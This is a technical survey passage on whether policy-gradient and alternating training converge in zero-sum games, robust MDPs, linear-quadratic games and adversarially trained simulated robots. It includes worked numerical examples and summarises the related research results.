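Hoffman and Karp's method solves a one-round game in every state before each update. Neural-network training cannot do this, so a policy gradient method estimates how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the return, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that benefits the player being trained. Finite games are useful for studying such methods because a table can hold each policy exactly, so any failure comes from the gradient steps and not from the network.

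### Why gradient steps circle

The function f(x, y) = xy shows the basic difficulty. The defender chooses x to raise f, the adversary chooses y to lower it, and the saddle point is at x = y = 0. This is the same game as matching pennies. If the defender shows heads with probability p and the adversary with probability q, the defender's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is xy with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1.

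The slope of f in the x direction is y, and its slope in the y direction is x. If both players take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment, the updates are

x → x + 0.1y and y → y − 0.1x

The cross terms cancel, so the new squared distance from the saddle point is 1.01(x² + y²). Each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005, and 1,000 steps multiply it by about 145. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With steps of size 0.01, the distance still grows by 65% over 10,000 steps.

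In matching pennies, x and y must stay between −1 and 1. If the defender starts at 55% heads and the adversary at 50%, the defender reaches 100% tails after about 470 steps. Both strategies then keep cycling near the limits, and the defender's worst-case return, −|x|, swings between about 0 and −1.

Alternating the updates, so that the adversary responds to the defender's new x instead of the old one, stops the outward spiral but not the circling. The quantity x² + 0.1xy + y² then stays constant, so the pair (x, y) moves around an ellipse forever. The averages of x and y still converge. Each defender update changes x by 0.1y, so the sum of the past values of y is ten times the total change in x. That change is bounded because x stays on the ellipse, so the average of y shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The same argument applies to x.

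Multiplicative weights, a classic method for one-round games, shows the same difference between the average and the last policy. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × payoff), where η is the step size and the payoff is what the action would earn against the opponent's current mixture, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent plays rock slightly too often, paper becomes slightly more profitable and its probability grows. The opponent then shifts towards scissors, which makes rock more profitable, and so on. Cen and Chi plot a run that begins close to the equilibrium, where each action has probability 1/3, and still cycles. But the average policy over T rounds approaches equilibrium with an error of order 1/√T, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

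### Gradient dominance

In a one-round game, the return is linear in each player's own probabilities. In a longer game, it contains products of probabilities from different states, so gradient training might stop at a policy that is only locally best.

Suppose a defender makes two successive choices, each A or B, against a fixed adversary. Its reward is 1 for A then A, 0.8 for B then B, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is a table with separate entries for the start, the state after A, and the state after B. A defender that always plays B gets 0.8, and no small change to its policy increases that reward. Playing A more often at the start lowers the reward, because the defender still plays B after A. Changing the choice after A has no effect, because the defender never reaches that state.

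The problem disappears if a tenth of training episodes begin in the state after A. The defender then learns to play A there, which makes A the better choice at the start, and training reaches the best policy. A property called gradient dominance makes this general. For a fixed adversary, let V⋆ be the best return any defender can earn and V(μ) the return of policy μ. As Cen and Chi set out for single-agent problems, a table with one free parameter per state and action satisfies

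V⋆ − V(μ) ≤ C/(1 − γ) × max over μ′ of (μ′ − μ) · ∇V(μ)

The last factor is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy μ′. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often training starts there. If C is finite and no small change improves the policy, the right-hand side is zero, so the policy is a best response to that adversary. But the bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99 and C = 10, a first-order gain of 0.001 guarantees only that the policy's return is within 1 of the best return.

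If gradient dominance holds for both players, any pair of policies where neither player can do better by making a small change is an equilibrium. Training therefore can't settle at a pair that isn't an equilibrium, but it can still cycle. In the xy game, for example, both slopes are zero only at the saddle point, yet simultaneous gradient steps move away from it.

### A slow defender and a fast adversary

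Using different step sizes can shrink the cycle for one player. In matching pennies, if the adversary keeps its step of 0.1 and the defender's is reduced to 0.001, the adversary reaches its most damaging choice before the defender has moved far, so the defender moves towards half-and-half. It then oscillates with x between about −0.1 and 0.1, because the amplitude is roughly the square root of the ratio of the step sizes. The defender's exploitability therefore stays at or below about 0.1, while the adversary keeps swinging between always heads and always tails.

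Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this approach works in finite zero-sum Markov games. The players do not need to know the rules or see each other's actions, because each estimates its gradient from the states, its rewards and its own actions in sampled episodes. The proof assumes that the game has a positive probability of ending at every step, that a two-player version of the coverage coefficient is finite, and that both players sometimes choose actions at random.

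Bringing the slow player's average exploitability down to ε requires a step size proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast player. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow player's step size is about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, and the other quantities in the assumptions. The exponents are probably larger than necessary because they were not optimised.

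The proof treats the fast player as an approximate best responder, so the slow player in effect follows the gradient of its worst-case return. This return has kinks wherever the most damaging reply changes, so the proof uses a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope. It shows that the envelope's slope becomes small, then uses gradient dominance to conclude that the worst-case return is close to the best possible.

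This result guarantees convergence, but not that worst-case performance improves monotonically. It applies to the average exploitability of the slow player's policies over training, so a policy picked at random from the run has low expected exploitability, but the last policy may not. A guarantee for the average policy would be weaker, because the individual policies could still be highly exploitable.

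The guarantee also depends on which player learns more slowly. If the defender learns faster, the theorem bounds only the adversary's exploitability, and the defender's policy can still swing from one extreme to the other. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether a method with equal, constant step sizes can make the last policies converge.

### The double loop and rectangular uncertainty

The adversary can also run to near-completion before every defender update. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, analyse this double loop, a gradient counterpart of Hoffman and Karp's method, for robust Markov decision processes. In these problems, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set, called the ambiguity set, and the defender minimises cost. Each round has two steps:

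1. Find transition probabilities whose cost to the current defender is within a tolerance of the worst case.
2. Take one gradient step on the defender's policy against those probabilities, then project the result back to valid action probabilities.

The tolerance must shrink by at least a factor of γ each round, so the adversary can be rough in early rounds but must become increasingly accurate. With suitable step sizes and finite coverage, the best policy found comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case cost after on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds.

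The phrase "best policy found" matters because a gradient step can lower the worst-case return even when the adversary is exact. In matching pennies, suppose the defender is at x = 0.02. The adversary's best response is y = −1, and a defender step of size 0.1 moves x to −0.08. The worst-case return falls from −0.02 to −0.08, whereas solving the one-round game would have moved x to 0. A designer therefore has to save the policies from each round and compare their worst-case returns.

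The first step is tractable only for some ambiguity sets. A set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state separately. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the stricter form, it also chooses separately for each action. Under s-rectangularity, the more general form, it chooses for the whole state without seeing the defender's action. An adversary in an ordinary Markov game has the same freedom, since its policy can specify any mixture of actions in each state.

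With separate choices, an algorithm can find the worst case by repeatedly looking one step ahead in each state, and it converges by the same contraction argument as for Shapley's operator. Separate choices also give the adversary's problem a version of gradient dominance, so gradient steps can solve it if the set is also convex. Without rectangularity, computing the worst case can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues' result for the outer loop still holds, but only if some other method supplies the worst case.

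Rectangularity can make the adversary unrealistically strong. Suppose a robot crosses two patches of floor with the same unknown friction. Low friction adds a penalty of 5 on the first patch and none on the second, and high friction does the reverse. The total penalty on a real floor is 5, but a rectangular adversary can raise it to 10 by choosing low friction on the first patch and high friction on the second. The bound remains valid for the real floor, but training may worsen ordinary performance to prepare for a combination of frictions that cannot occur.

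The shrinking tolerance also lengthens the adversary's loop. With gradient steps, the published bound on the loop's length grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. For γ = 0.99, the tolerance after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.00004 of its starting value, so the bound is at least 500 million times larger. One-step lookahead takes much less computation. Each further application multiplies the error by γ, so the loop needs only about one more application per round.

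The constants in the outer loop are also very large. For 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound exceeds 10²⁰ rounds even when the target accuracy is a tenth of the largest possible cost. The method converged far faster in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the error fell towards zero on 50 randomly generated problems of each type. On an inventory problem, it also reached a much lower worst-case cost than ordinary policy gradient, which was not designed to reduce that cost.

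The inner loop may be unnecessary. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves convergence to the global optimum at the same 1/ε⁴ rate without an inner loop, and reports faster and more stable convergence than a double-loop method in its experiments. It leaves noisy gradients and function approximation to future work.

### Making the last policy converge

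A designer usually wants to deploy the final policy, and two changes to the updates can make it converge. The first, called optimism, replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This accounts for the opponent's expected next move and damps the rotation. In the xy game with step size 0.1, simultaneous optimistic updates shrink the distance from the saddle point about 160-fold over 1,000 steps, whereas plain updates increase it 145-fold.

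The second modification is entropy regularisation, which rewards each player for randomising. It adds to each player's return a weight τ times the entropy of their policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. In a one-round game, this adds curvature to the return and makes the equilibrium unique. Cen and Chi describe results for multiplicative weights with both modifications, in which the distance from the regularised equilibrium is multiplied by about 1 − ητ at each step. The guarantee applies to both players' last policies and doesn't require one player to learn more slowly than the other.

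However, the regularised equilibrium differs from the original one. In the version of matching pennies where a match on heads pays 3, the equilibrium defender shows heads a third of the time and guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3. With τ = 1, the regularised defender shows heads about 47% of the time and guarantees only 0.07. With τ = 0.1, it shows heads about 35% of the time and guarantees 0.31, but the error shrinks about ten times more slowly at the same step size.

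For Markov games, the method combines these policy updates with gradual updates of the estimated values. It comes within ε of an equilibrium of the original game in on the order of |S|/((1 − γ)⁵ε) steps, ignoring logarithms, where |S| is the number of states. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is ten billion. The analysis assumes exact values instead of estimates from sampled episodes.

Badger and colleagues show that if training converges to a pair of policies where neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone, the defender's worst-case return is within 2ε of the best possible. This guarantee applies to the final policy, and earlier updates may lower the worst-case return.

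### What a neural network removes

All of these theorems rely on a table in which each state has its own parameters. A network shares its weights between states, so improving the policy in one state can harm it in another. The two-choice example shows how this destroys gradient dominance. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability of A in every state, and a tenth of episodes still start in the state after A. The return is then

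0.9(w² + 0.8(1 − w)²) + 0.1w

Always playing A earns 1, and always playing B earns 0.72. But if w starts below about 0.41, gradient training moves it to 0 and stops at the worse policy. The table would have reached the best policy from the same starting behaviour, so the shared weight causes this failure, not the game or a lack of coverage.

With two players, gradient training can stop at a pair of strategies that is not even a local equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies the function θ²ω² − θω, where the defender chooses θ to raise it and the adversary chooses ω to lower it, both between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, with value 0, but both slopes are also zero wherever θω = 0.5. Starting from θ = 1.2 and ω = 0.9, very small gradient steps lead to about θ = 1.46 and ω = 0.34.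 The defender's slope is zero there because its return, −0.25, is the lowest possible against that adversary, while θ = −2 would give about 1.15.

Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to the gradient steps. They prove that in this example the noise, on average, moves the pair off the curve of false stopping points and towards the equilibrium. The proof does not show that noise has the same effect in a large network.

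The proofs also require the set of policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. Gradient dominance compares the current policy with the best one along a straight line between them, and a network may be unable to represent some policies on that line. The network may also be unable to represent the equilibrium, as in matching pennies when it can output only deterministic actions.

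Even a policy stored as a table can train very slowly if it uses a softmax, as networks commonly do. A softmax turns unrestricted scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so a very unlikely action has almost no gradient. Cen and Chi cite single-agent problems in which softmax policy gradient converges to the best policy, but the number of steps needed just to come within 0.15 of the best return grows faster than exponentially in 1/(1 − γ). *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a double-loop method with global convergence for softmax policies in robust problems, but this result does not restore the guarantees lost when states share weights.

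### How hard the general problem is

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that, without gradient dominance or some other special structure, even a slower algorithm is unlikely to always find a local equilibrium for one broad class of problems. In this class, the function must be smooth but can have any number of hills and valleys in each player's variables. A local equilibrium here is a point at which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how quickly the slope can change.

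Finding that point is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general algorithm, and it includes finding Nash equilibria in games that are not zero-sum. The paper also proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that an algorithm that learns about the function only by querying its value and gradient needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/ε and the two smoothness constants. When δ is comparable to the size of the whole permitted set, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

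The number of queries needed to find a local minimum of a similar function grows only in proportion to 1/ε, because a single minimising player avoids the cycles described above. Each improving step lowers the value, so the path cannot return to its start. When two players take turns to improve, one lowers the value and the other raises it, so the path can return to its start.

The 2020 hardness result is for problems where the permitted values of one player's variables depend on the other's. In robot training, the limit on the adversary's force does not change with the defender's weights, so the result does not directly apply. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that such a dependence makes the problem PPAD-hard even for functions that are linear in each player's variables separately, like xy.

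Two 2026 papers remove the restriction. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness when each variable ranges freely between 0 and 1. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves unconditionally that, in the same setting, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the dimension even at moderate accuracy. It also notes that with independent constraints, local solutions are still tractable if the function is concave for the maximising player, however irregular it is for the minimising player.

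The hard examples in both papers need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extends hardness to two dimensions, but only for CLS, a smaller class contained in PPAD. Searching a fine grid finds an approximate solution in two dimensions, so this result matters only when the required accuracy is very high.

These are worst-case results over a broad class of smooth functions, so they do not contradict the theorems for tables or show that training a particular robot or car is hard. Unless PPAD problems are easy, they rule out an efficient guarantee for adversarial training that relies only on smooth networks and gradient steps. Even if PPAD problems are easy, the query bound rules out such a guarantee for methods that use only function values and gradients. The target in these results is also weaker than an equilibrium, so the false stopping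 points in Kamalaruban and colleagues' example would count as solutions. A convergence proof for neural policies therefore has to use another property of the game, such as the special form of linear systems with quadratic costs.

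## Linear systems with quadratic costs

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so no table can hold a policy for them. Control theory has a standard model with continuous states and actions, the linear-quadratic game, whose equilibrium is still simple enough to calculate. It suits machines that must stay near a target, such as a drone holding its position. The state x lists how far the machine is from the target, the defender chooses a control u, and the adversary chooses a disturbance w. The next state is

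x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw

where A, B and C are fixed matrices. Each step's cost rises with the squares of the state and the control and falls with the square of the disturbance. The defender minimises the total cost over an unlimited future, without discounting, and the adversary maximises it. The measure of robustness is now the worst-case cost, and lower is better.

The disturbance term penalizes the adversary for the square of each push but sets no limit on its force, whereas Pinto and colleagues cap the force. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) calls this version "soft-constrained" and relates the game to two older problems. Without an adversary, the game becomes the linear-quadratic regulator, the textbook way to design a controller. With a worst-case disturbance of limited average power and no random noise, it becomes H-infinity control,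 which limits how strongly a system amplifies disturbances.

Under standard conditions, both players use fixed linear rules at equilibrium, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, where K and L come from solving a matrix equation called a Riccati equation. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) cites a result that restricting the players to such rules loses no generality. The class of linear policies therefore contains the equilibrium, which removes one of the difficulties that neural networks create.

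The game is still not easy to optimise, because the cost is in general neither convex in K nor concave in L. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) shows this, but also proves that, under mild conditions, any stable pair at which both gradients are zero is the equilibrium. Under those conditions, the false stopping points described in the previous section do not occur, so if training fails, the cause is the order and size of the updates or the starting policy.

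### A system with one state

One example is the system x′ = x + u + w, with cost x² + u² − 5w² per step and control u = −kx. Without a disturbance, each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, so the system is stable for any k between 0 and 2.

Now let the adversary use w = lx. The state is multiplied by 1 − k + l, and as long as this factor stays between −1 and 1, the total cost is

(1 + k² − 5l²) / (1 − (1 − k + l)²) × x²

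where x is the starting state. At k = 0.3, the cost is 2.14x² with no disturbance, 4.7x² at l = 0.2, 34x² at l = 0.29 and 322x² at l = 0.299. It has no upper limit as l approaches 0.3. At that point the adversary almost cancels the control, so the state hardly shrinks, and each step still costs the defender about 0.64x² after the adversary has paid for its push. A stronger controller makes this attack unprofitable. Cancelling a gain of k leaves a cost of (1 − 4k²)x² per step, which is positive only if k is below 0.5.

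To find the worst case when it is finite, suppose that it equals Px² from any state x. The adversary then chooses w to maximise −5w² + P((1 − k)x + w)². If P is above 5, a larger push always pays for itself and there is no maximum. If P is below 5, the maximum is P̃(1 − k)²x², with P̃ = 5P/(5 − P), so P must satisfy

P = 1 + k² + P̃(1 − k)²

This is a Riccati equation for one fixed controller. For k = 0.3 it has no real solution. For k = 0.7 the smaller solution, about 1.73, is the worst-case cost. Choosing k to minimise P gives the equilibrium, where P = (1 + √6)/2 ≈ 1.725, k = P − 1 and l = k/5.

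| k | Cost without disturbance (× x²) | Worst-case cost (× x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.14 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| 0.618 (ordinary regulator) | 1.618 | 1.788 |
| 0.7 | 1.637 | 1.728 |
| 0.725 (equilibrium) | 1.650 | 1.725 |
| 1.2 | 2.54 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 4.33 | infinite |

Controllers with k above about 1.275 also have no finite worst-case cost, because they overshoot the target and the adversary can amplify the overshoot. The equilibrium controller's cost is 2% higher than the ordinary regulator's without disturbances and 3.5% lower in the worst case. The penalty on w sets how robust the controller must be. If it falls from 5 to 3, the ordinary regulator no longer has a finite worst-case cost, and below 2 no controller has one.

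A finite worst case also bounds the cost in deployment. For any sequence of disturbances, linear or not, the sum of x² + u² is at most P times the square of the starting state plus five times the sum of w². Suppose the real machine follows x′ = x + u + 0.5 sin x, and treat the sine term as the disturbance. Since |sin x| is at most |x|, 5w² is at most 1.25x², while x² + u² is 1.49x² when k = 0.7. The sum of x² is therefore at most about 7.2 times the square of the starting state, so the machine settles at its target. With k = 0.3, by contrast, small deviations grow by about 20% per step. Pinto and colleagues hypothesised that robustness to pushes carries over to modelling errors, and in this setting that can be proved for errors that are small relative to the state.

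### How greedy alternation fails

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues to linear-quadratic games. They used exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain the problems they found. Their main example has a single state variable x. With control u = −Kx and disturbance w = −Lx, each step multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The penalty coefficient on the disturbance is 2.0736, and the equilibrium is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

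In the first test, the defender starts at K = −4.6. This controller is stable without a disturbance, shrinking the state to 63% of its size at each time step. With the defender fixed, the adversary's gradient steps still lead directly to values of L that make the system unstable, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. Smaller steps cannot help because the adversary has no best response to this K. In this system, the worst-case cost is finite only for K between about −6.66 and −4.95.

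The second test starts inside that range, at K = −6.6, and gives each player 100 updates per turn. The adversary converges to its best response, L = −2.56. The defender then trains against this fixed adversary and destabilises the system, again even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. This happens because the adversary's disturbance is proportional to the state, so the penalty on it grows with the state. At L = −2.56, the state cost minus this penalty is about −12.6x², so the defender can lower its cost by letting the state grow. Its cost falls without limit as K rises towards −2.92, where the system stops being stable, and a training curve would show this as rapid improvement.

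Alternation can also fail in the game with price 5, though less dramatically. Suppose the defender starts at k = 1.2, which has a finite worst-case cost but overshoots the target. The adversary's best response is w = −0.229x, which increases the overshoot. The same push would help a gentler controller return the state to its target, so the defender's best response is to reduce k to 0.393. The defender's cost against the current adversary falls from 2.67x² to 1.04x², well below the value of the game, but its worst-case cost rises from 2.67x² to infinity, so the adversary's next problem has no solution. If the defender starts at k = 0.7 instead, the same procedure moves to 0.733, then 0.722, and converges.

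Monitoring the cost does not reliably reveal such failures. Bu and colleagues point out that the cost can stay finite in an unstable system, because the penalty on the adversary's actions can cancel the defender's losses. With k = 0.3 and l = 0.467, for example, the state grows by 17% per step while the cost of every step is about zero.

### Why the double loop stays safe

Zhang, Hu and Başar call a controller robustly stabilising if it keeps the undisturbed system stable and its Riccati equation has a solution small enough for the adversary to have a finite best response. In the game with price 5, this means k strictly between 0.5 and about 1.275. Their proposed algorithm starts from such a controller and repeats two steps:

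1. Train the adversary to its best response, starting from a stable pair such as the current controller with no disturbance.
2. Take one natural gradient step on the defender's policy. A natural gradient is an ordinary gradient with a correction that removes the effect of how much training visits each direction of the state space.

The proof that this preserves robust stability can be followed in the one-state game. Let P be the current worst-case cost. Suppose a defender with gain κ plays one step against the most damaging disturbance, after which each unit of x² costs P. Its total is

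(1 + κ² + P̃(1 − κ)²) x²

For the current gain, κ = k, this equals Px². It is a parabola in κ with its minimum at P̃/(1 + P̃). If the step size is at most 1/(2(1 + P̃)), the update moves towards the minimum without passing it, so the total for the new gain is no higher than Px². The new controller's worst-case cost is then at most P, by Hoffman and Karp's argument for finite games with the signs reversed.

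With the largest permitted step, the update in the one-state game is exactly Hoffman and Karp's improvement step. Starting from the k = 1.2 that defeated greedy alternation, it gives:

| Round | Greedy alternation: k | Worst-case cost (× x²) | Double loop: k | Worst-case cost (× x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.200 | 2.669 | 1.200 | 2.669 |
| 1 | 0.393 | infinite | 0.851 | 1.786 |
| 2 | stops | – | 0.735 | 1.7252 |
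| 3 | – | – | 0.725 | 1.7247 |

In larger systems P is a matrix, and the argument bounds the worst-case cost from every starting state. An ordinary gradient step lowers the average cost over starting states but may raise the cost from some of them, as Bu and colleagues note, so this proof does not cover such steps.

The algorithm's worst-case performance therefore improves monotonically, and its latest policy converges. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove a convergence rate of order 1/N after N defender updates, with faster rates near the equilibrium. In matching pennies, a gradient step against an exact adversary could make the worst case worse, because the adversary's best response jumps from one side to the other. Here, the adversary's best response to a robustly stabilising controller K is unique and varies smoothly with K, so a small enough step cannot make the worst case worse.

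The convergence theorem for the defender assumes that the adversary reaches its best response exactly. In simulations, Zhang, Hu and Başar also tried schemes that need less computation. When the starting policy was robustly stabilising, training worked well with one adversary update per defender update, and also with simultaneous updates using the same step size. With other finite numbers of adversary updates, training from such policies sometimes failed to converge or lost robust stability along the way. From other starting policies, these schemes worked in some cases but not in others. More adversary training is therefore not always safer unless it brings the adversary close to a best response, and no theorem yet establishes which starting policies suit the schemes that need less computation.

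### Letting the adversary lead

The two 2019 papers had already obtained global convergence with a different method. Zhang, Yang and Başar put the adversary in the outer loop. For each adversary gain L, the defender solves an ordinary regulator problem before the adversary takes one gradient step. After each step, the method projects L back into a set where the state's cost still exceeds the adversary's penalty, so a large state never benefits the defender. In the game with penalty weight 5, this requires |l| to stay below about 0.447, and the equilibrium value of 0.145 satisfies it.

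They prove that the average squared size of the projected gradient falls in inverse proportion to the number of updates. Near the equilibrium, the error in the cost shrinks by a constant factor per update. In their simulations, the algorithm often converged without the projection.

The assumption that the equilibrium lies inside the projection set is restrictive. At the equilibrium of the 2020 example, the state cost minus the penalty on the adversary's action is about −0.62x², so the projection would keep the adversary from reaching the equilibrium. Bu and colleagues remove both the projection and this assumption. Either player can lead, depending on which of two technical conditions the game satisfies. If the leader uses natural gradients, the convergence guarantee is similar to the 2019 one. If it uses a quasi-Newton method, which also accounts for curvature, the error after each update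 is at most a constant times the square of the previous error.

Some of the proofs are disputed. Bu and colleagues argue that the projection does not by itself ensure that the defender can stabilise the system. According to the NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, its authors claimed that an earlier proof, apparently the one by Bu and colleagues, contains a technical error. The main text of the published paper does not repeat the claim, and it adapts one of Bu and colleagues' arguments for its own inner loop.

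The choice of leader also determines what guarantees a designer has if training stops early. If the adversary leads, training can usually start from zero disturbance, so a starting point is easy to find. As in finite games, however, only the adversary's policy is sure to improve at each step, and the defender's worst-case cost may be infinite for much of the run. For example, with a disturbance penalty of 3, the first defender is the ordinary regulator, k = 0.618, whose worst-case cost is infinite, although the equilibrium controller, k = 0.823, has a finite one. If the defender leads, every intermediate controller is robustly stabilising, but the designer must supply a robustly stabilising controller to start from.

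### Finding a safe start

Zhang, Hu and Başar search for that first controller with the H-infinity norm, which measures the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, weighted by the costs. A stable controller is robustly stabilising exactly when this norm is below 1. In the game with price 5, the norm is

√((1 + k²)/5) / (1 − |1 − k|)

The norm equals 1.56 at k = 0.3 and 0.78 at k = 0.7. The search changes each entry of K slightly, measures how the norm responds, and moves K in the direction that lowers the norm until it is below 1. Starting from K = −4.6, which had failed earlier, the search produced a controller from which even single alternating updates converged. In a second example that had failed, three training schemes converged after the same search.

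The search needs a controller that already stabilises the undisturbed system, and no one has yet proved that it succeeds. Once the search brings the norm below 1, the controller is robustly stable and its worst-case cost is finite, so the adversarial training only preserves that stability and lowers the cost. In the one-state example, a search that stopped just above k = 0.5 would leave a worst-case cost of nearly 2.5x², and the double loop would reduce it to 1.725x².

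One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why a designer who knows A, B and C would not use classical robust control. Solving the Riccati equation is the more direct method for a known linear system. The gradient methods are more useful when the matrices are unknown, because algorithms can estimate both the gradients and the H-infinity norm from data.

### Learning from samples

A model-free method has to estimate its gradients, for example by perturbing K at random and measuring the change in cost. Noise in these estimates is more dangerous in the game than in the ordinary regulator problem. In the one-state regulator, the cost rises to infinity as the controller approaches instability, so a method that keeps lowering the cost stays away from the boundary. In the game, the worst-case cost rises only to 2.5x² as k falls to 0.5 and is infinite below that, so a noisy step can push k below 0.5 without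 the cost first rising much.

*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) studies the sample complexity of this problem, which is the amount of data that learning requires. *Learning Zero-sum Linear Quadratic Games With Improved Sample Complexity And Last-iterate Convergence* (2023) studies games with a fixed number of steps. An earlier nested method for these games needed polynomially many samples in 1/ε to come within ε of equilibrium. The 2023 paper gives a simpler nested method, reports that it improves sample complexity by several orders of magnitude, and proves convergence of the last policy.

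A safe start is still needed when the number of steps is limited. At k = 0.3, the adversary can force an unlimited cost in six steps. The worst-case cost of the last five steps is 6.4x², and 6.4 exceeds the penalty of 5, so the adversary gains more the larger it makes its first push.

*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence of actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and an estimate of its value together. It uses an equivalence between playing against an adversary and penalising risky outcomes. For the single-player regulator, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* shows that policy iteration tolerates small errors at every step. That result is encouraging for approximate training, but it doesn't cover games, where the adversary's best response can cease to exist.

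### Beyond linear systems

The NeurIPS reviewers noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and that the 2020 analysis requires the controller to observe the full state. Engineers often approximate a nonlinear machine with a linear model near its operating point. The guarantee then holds as long as the approximation error stays small relative to the state and control, as in the sine example. A walking robot may not meet this condition, because its motion changes abruptly when a foot strikes the ground, however small its deviation from the intended path.

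The failures also may not carry over to training in which the adversary's force is limited. If that force cannot exceed c, the controller with k = 0.3 eventually keeps the state within about c/0.3 of its target, and the cost is no longer infinite. The examples of Zhang, Hu and Başar show that exact gradients and tiny steps are not enough to make alternation safe, but they do not prove that force-limited training destabilises robots. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar risk for systems that are hard to stabilise. In these systems, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy, and an overly strong adversary can destabilise training and make the policy less robust.

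The convergence results also require the two players' costs to be exactly opposed. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff, Jordan and colleagues (2020) drop this requirement and easily generate many linear-quadratic games in which policy gradient avoids the equilibrium, even when it starts nearby. Giving the adversary its own objective, such as causing collisions, can therefore remove the convergence guarantee even if the system is linear.

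The proof does not apply to a neural policy, which has no matrix P to bound the future cost from every state and no update that improves this bound in all states at once. The designer also cannot use a Riccati equation to check whether the starting network has a finite worst case. If the trained network is smooth, the designer can linearize it near the target and compute the H-infinity norm there, but this test covers only small deviations.

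## Simulated robots under disturbing forces

Researchers can't certify a walking robot's worst case by solving a Riccati equation, so when they train one against an adversary, they rely on experiments. Most use the physics simulator MuJoCo and a few standard robots, such as the hopper and the half-cheetah. Most later methods keep the alternating training scheme that Pinto and colleagues used in 2017 and change one part of it, such as what the adversary controls, its strength or its reward.

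### The 2017 algorithm

The defender and the adversary are neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Both observe the robot's state, such as its joint angles and velocities. At every time step, the defender drives the joints while the adversary applies forces to body parts that the designer chose. The adversary pushes on the centre of a swimming robot, both feet of a two-legged walker, and the middle of a pole balanced on a cart. Choosing where the forces act lets the designer target known weak points and give the adversary powers that the defender lacks.

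Both networks start from random weights. Each iteration of training then has two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of episodes with both networks acting, then update the defender from its own actions and rewards. Do this N_μ times.
2. Hold the defender fixed. Run new episodes, then update the adversary from its own actions and the negated rewards. Do this N_ν times.

The updates use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The designer sets N_μ and N_ν in advance, and training ends after a fixed number of iterations, 100 for the pole and 500 for the other robots. The algorithm never checks whether the adversary is close to a best response before the defender's next turn.

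Hoffman and Karp's guarantee required a full best response, a separate table entry for each state, and exact values. Here the adversary stops after N_ν updates, each network shares its weights across all states, and both players learn from sampled episodes. The states and actions are also continuous, so Shapley's theorem does not cover the game. Pinto and colleagues do not prove a new guarantee. They note that solving a one-round game at every step would take too much computation, and aim instead for a pair of policies whose return approaches the value of the game. Alternating updates like these can fail even in linear systems with exact gradients, so the support for the method is empirical.

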